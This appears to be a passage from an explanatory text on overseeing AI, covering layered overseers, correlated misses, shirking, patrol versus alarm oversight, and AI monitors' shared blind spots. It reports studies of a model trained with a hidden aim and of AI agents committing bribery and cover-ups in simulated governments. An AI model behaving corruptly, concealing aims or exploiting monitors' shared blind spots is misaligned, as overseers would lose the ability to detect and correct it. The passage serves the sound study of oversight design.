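Bans on taking industry jobs after leaving government involve a similar trade-off. A five-year ban would make officials less likely to do favours for a future employer, but a 30-year-old engineer might refuse a government post that kept them out of industry until they were nearly 40. A government could apply the long ban to the few people who make the final decision on releases, and a much shorter one to the engineers who run the tests.

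## Do several imperfect overseers add up to a reliable one?

Most current plans for AI use several overseers, in the hope that one will catch what another misses or keeps quiet about. Engineers call this defence in depth. The psychologist James Reason compared it to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, which all have holes but let nothing through unless the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind uses it against misuse.

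### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose four overseers check the model in the release example: the company's safety team, an outside auditor, a government institute and a board committee. Any one of them can stop the launch, and each misses 20% of real dangers. If their misses are independent, only 0.16% of dangers get past all four (0.2⁴).

Now suppose that half of each overseer's misses come from a shared cause, such as tests that can't reveal the danger. For 10% of dangers, nobody notices anything. For the other 90%, each overseer still misses about 11%, which brings their individual total back to 20%. The chance that all four miss a danger is then

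0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁴ ≈ 0.1001

or about 10%.

| Overseers | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if half of each one's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

When overseers' mistakes share a cause, a second overseer is well worth having, but later ones add almost nothing. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. The DC-10 airliner, for example, had several hydraulic lines so that it could survive losing one, but an accident destroyed the part of the plane that held them all.

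If a shared cause accounts for only one in twenty of each overseer's misses, about 1.1% of dangers still get past all four, seven times the figure for independent overseers. Extra overseers also raise more false alarms. If each one independently objects to 5% of harmless models, four of them will hold up about 19%.

A government could estimate how much two evaluators' misses overlap by having researchers train hidden flaws into some models. Suppose each evaluator misses 20 of 100 planted flaws. If their misses are independent, they should have about four in common. If they have 11 in common, about half of each evaluator's misses probably have a shared cause. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test, in which four teams looked for a hidden aim it had trained into a model. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model and couldn't see its inner workings or training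 data, did not.

### What AI's overseers have in common

The developer supplies most of the evidence about its own model. If a company scientist dismisses strange test results as a fault and leaves them out of the report, the auditor, the institute and the board committee will all read the same reassuring account. Running their own tests won't help these overseers much if they all use the same ones. For example, if they all test the model with single questions, they will all miss a danger that appears only after several days of work.

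Overseers who never meet can also depend on the same funder. Under the White House Accord, for instance, each company pays for all four layers of its own controls. Evaluators, regulators and safety teams also recruit from the same small group of specialists. These specialists could share a mistaken theory about which warning signs matter and be reluctant to embarrass their friends.

A race puts pressure on everyone at once. In the month before a rival's launch, the safety team gets less time, the auditor's client gets impatient, and officials worry that another country will take the lead. The race may also push companies toward technical safeguards that share the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI safe against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three methods that fit easily into current training shared almost all their weaknesses. The methods with the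 fewest weaknesses would cost more or produce less capable models, so a company afraid of falling behind is unlikely to choose them. The analysis was exploratory and covered only technical methods, but companies may choose auditors in much the same way.

### When another guard makes things worse

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. The designer Don Norman summarises Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). New guards may share the old guards' weaknesses. Guards may shirk because each expects someone else to check. And people who feel safer may take more risks, which Norman compares to drivers speeding up once they have seat belts.

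Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft in 2004. Someone had apparently installed its switches upside down, and more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft without noticing.

In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards each is 0% effective. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this collapse depends on subtracting a fixed number of points, and that each new guard more plausibly reduces the others' effectiveness by a percentage of its current level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

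| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each reduces the others by 15% | Each reduces the others by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn also explained why extra guards might make each other more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but they might stay and fight if they had more colleagues. An evaluator who objects to a launch may likewise find it easier to stand firm if a second evaluator agrees.

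Bunn knew of no public data on how strong these effects were. According to the transcript of CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan later described the exchange as "more theoretical" and said good empirical work had been lacking. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan used a computer simulation and found that shared weaknesses could make adding guards backfire and shirking made this worse, but extra risk-taking alone did not have this effect.

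Shirking could easily cancel the benefit of a new AI evaluator. Suppose a company's safety team misses 10% of dangers, and the government adds an evaluator who independently misses 40%. Together they should miss 4%. But if the safety team cuts its testing because the government will check anyway, and starts to miss 30%, together they miss 12%, which is more than the safety team originally missed alone.

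Whether a second overseer improves reliability depends largely on what happens when it finds a mistake. In Gujarat, repeat tests made auditors more careful because their pay depended on the results. If the second overseer quietly corrects the mistake instead, the first has less reason to be careful.

More overseers also mean more people who could betray the system. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Each additional evaluator with a copy of a model's weights is another person who could steal them.

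### Police patrols and fire alarms

Overseers are less likely to share weaknesses if they learn about problems in different ways. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for legislators to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, then wait for complaints.

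McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms. Magazinnik explains in *Introduction to the American Political Process* that legislators who rely on alarms spend time only on problems their constituents care about, get credit for fixing them, and leave most of the monitoring to others. A Congress that rarely inspects an agency may therefore still be overseeing it.

Patrols can work even when the public is ignorant or inattentive, because nobody outside has to notice the harm, but the inspectors must be competent, honest and willing to look. With alarms, the people who suffer the harm tell officials where it is, so the system can work with lazy officials and, to some extent, ignorant ones. But the victims must be able to recognise the harm and its cause, and an official must respond.

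When software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person can complain in time for an official to correct the decision, but a complaint from the first victim of an epidemic comes too late to prevent it. Prevention requires patrols, or alarms from people who see the danger earlier, such as company staff or outside researchers. How much legislators learn from alarms depends partly on how hard the alarms are to sound, which Lupia and McCubbins (1994) studied in *Learning from Oversight*. Legal protection for employees who report dangers would make alarms easier to sound.

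Organised groups also sound alarms more readily than scattered individuals, as Stigler's theory would predict. A legislator who relied only on alarms might hear mostly from companies whose launches were delayed, and conclude that the main problem with AI evaluators was that they were slow.

### AI monitors and simulated governments

An AI monitor is a model that watches what another AI system does and flags or blocks anything suspicious. It has no financial or career interests and doesn't get tired, so it seems to remove the need for overseers who have good motives and can't be corrupted. In Anthropic's test with professional coders, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But the company that trains or buys a monitor still has motives, and it decides how strict the monitor should be.

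*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) argues that when a government automates its own checks, the standardised AI review can become predictable to officials who later inherit it, including those who want to abuse power. In a traditional agency, such officials would have to persuade many people who each interpret the rules a little differently. The argument rests on a mathematical model, not on data.

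It is also unclear whether AI systems behave honestly when they hold power. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had AI agents play institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a central bank in simulated governments. They tried six models in three structures, which they labelled communist (concentrated executive power), socialist (an elected parliament and a planning commission) and US federal (separate branches of government). Another AI model then searched 28,112 transcript segments for bribery, fraud, cover-ups and similar abuses. The table shows the share of simulations with at least one such abuse for three of the models.

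| Model playing the officials | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "US federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that failed almost everywhere. They credit distributed authority and collective oversight for the low rates in the socialist structure. The federal results don't fit this explanation well, because that structure also divided power, and Claude did worse in it than under concentrated power. The federal structure had the most agents, 28 compared with 21 and 23 in the others, and a single flagged segment made a whole simulation count as a failure. More agents may have produced more opportunities for a flag.

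Each figure in the table comes from only 8 to 12 simulations, so the gap between 40% and 80% for Claude is a difference of about four simulations. On a sample of 200 segments, the AI judge caught 74% of those that human reviewers considered corrupt, and 82% of its flags matched their verdict. Vedanta and Kumaraguru write that light safeguards, such as a charter forbidding bribes, helped in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe failures, though their table comparing safeguards gives no scores. The study shows that replacing people with AI doesn't guarantee honest behaviour. It doesn't show how often AI officials would be corrupt in a real government, and its agents were playing officials, not monitoring another AI.

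### Shared blind spots

Even a perfectly honest AI monitor may miss the same things as other monitors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per question. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, their answers contain about as much independent information as

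n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

separate votes. For Kohli's nine judges, that is about 2.2 votes, and even a thousand similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that ten human answers were worth between four and six votes.

In the earlier example of four overseers, the correlation between any two overseers' misses is 0.44. Assuming that half of their misses share a cause is therefore fairly realistic for AI judges, at least on this kind of task, though safety monitoring might be different.

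Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that using models from different developers did little to prevent shared mistakes. They used 15 models to judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

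If two checkers miss shares *p* and *q* of the dangers, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share they both miss is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If two monitors each miss 20% of problems, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of problems both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each monitor's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces that share to 4.2%. Two similar monitors can therefore be safer than two less similar ones if each is more accurate.

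Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that errors are more closely correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

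Panels of AI judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 AI judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any one of them alone. But in Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

### Which overseers to pair

An overseer who makes different mistakes can be worth more than a better one who makes the same mistakes. Suppose a safety team misses 20% of dangers. If a second team misses only 10%, all of which the first team also misses, together they miss 10%. If the first team were instead paired with an overseer who misses 40% for unrelated reasons, together they would miss 8%.

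AI monitors and human specialists complement each other. The monitor can read every action an agent takes without tiring, while the specialist can investigate a few cases in depth and collect evidence the monitor never had. The specialist should also review a random sample of what the monitor passed, because otherwise the specialist sees only the cases the monitor flags. This pair still misses dangers that look harmless to both, and rare ones that the monitor passes and the sample leaves out.

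Inspectors whom the developer neither chooses nor pays would work well with a complaints system open to users, staff and outside researchers. Inspectors can find harms that victims can't see, and complaints can expose an inspector who was lazy or too friendly with the developer. Neither helps much with a catastrophe that gives no early warning and that nobody has thought to test for.

Experts who estimate risks and a citizens' assembly that decides how much risk to allow also have different weaknesses. But the citizens depend on the experts' estimate. If it is ten times too low, they could approve a model that exceeds their own limit. The limit also needs to be legally binding.

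The company's own safety staff and a public agency may be the most valuable pair of overseers for the release decision. The staff see the odd runs first, but they depend on the company for their jobs. The agency can order a delay but may never hear about the runs. A protected way for staff to report directly to the agency would let it act on what they know. This would not help if the staff mistook the runs for a faulty test, because they would not think to report them. It could also fail if the government wanted to win the race as badly as the company did.
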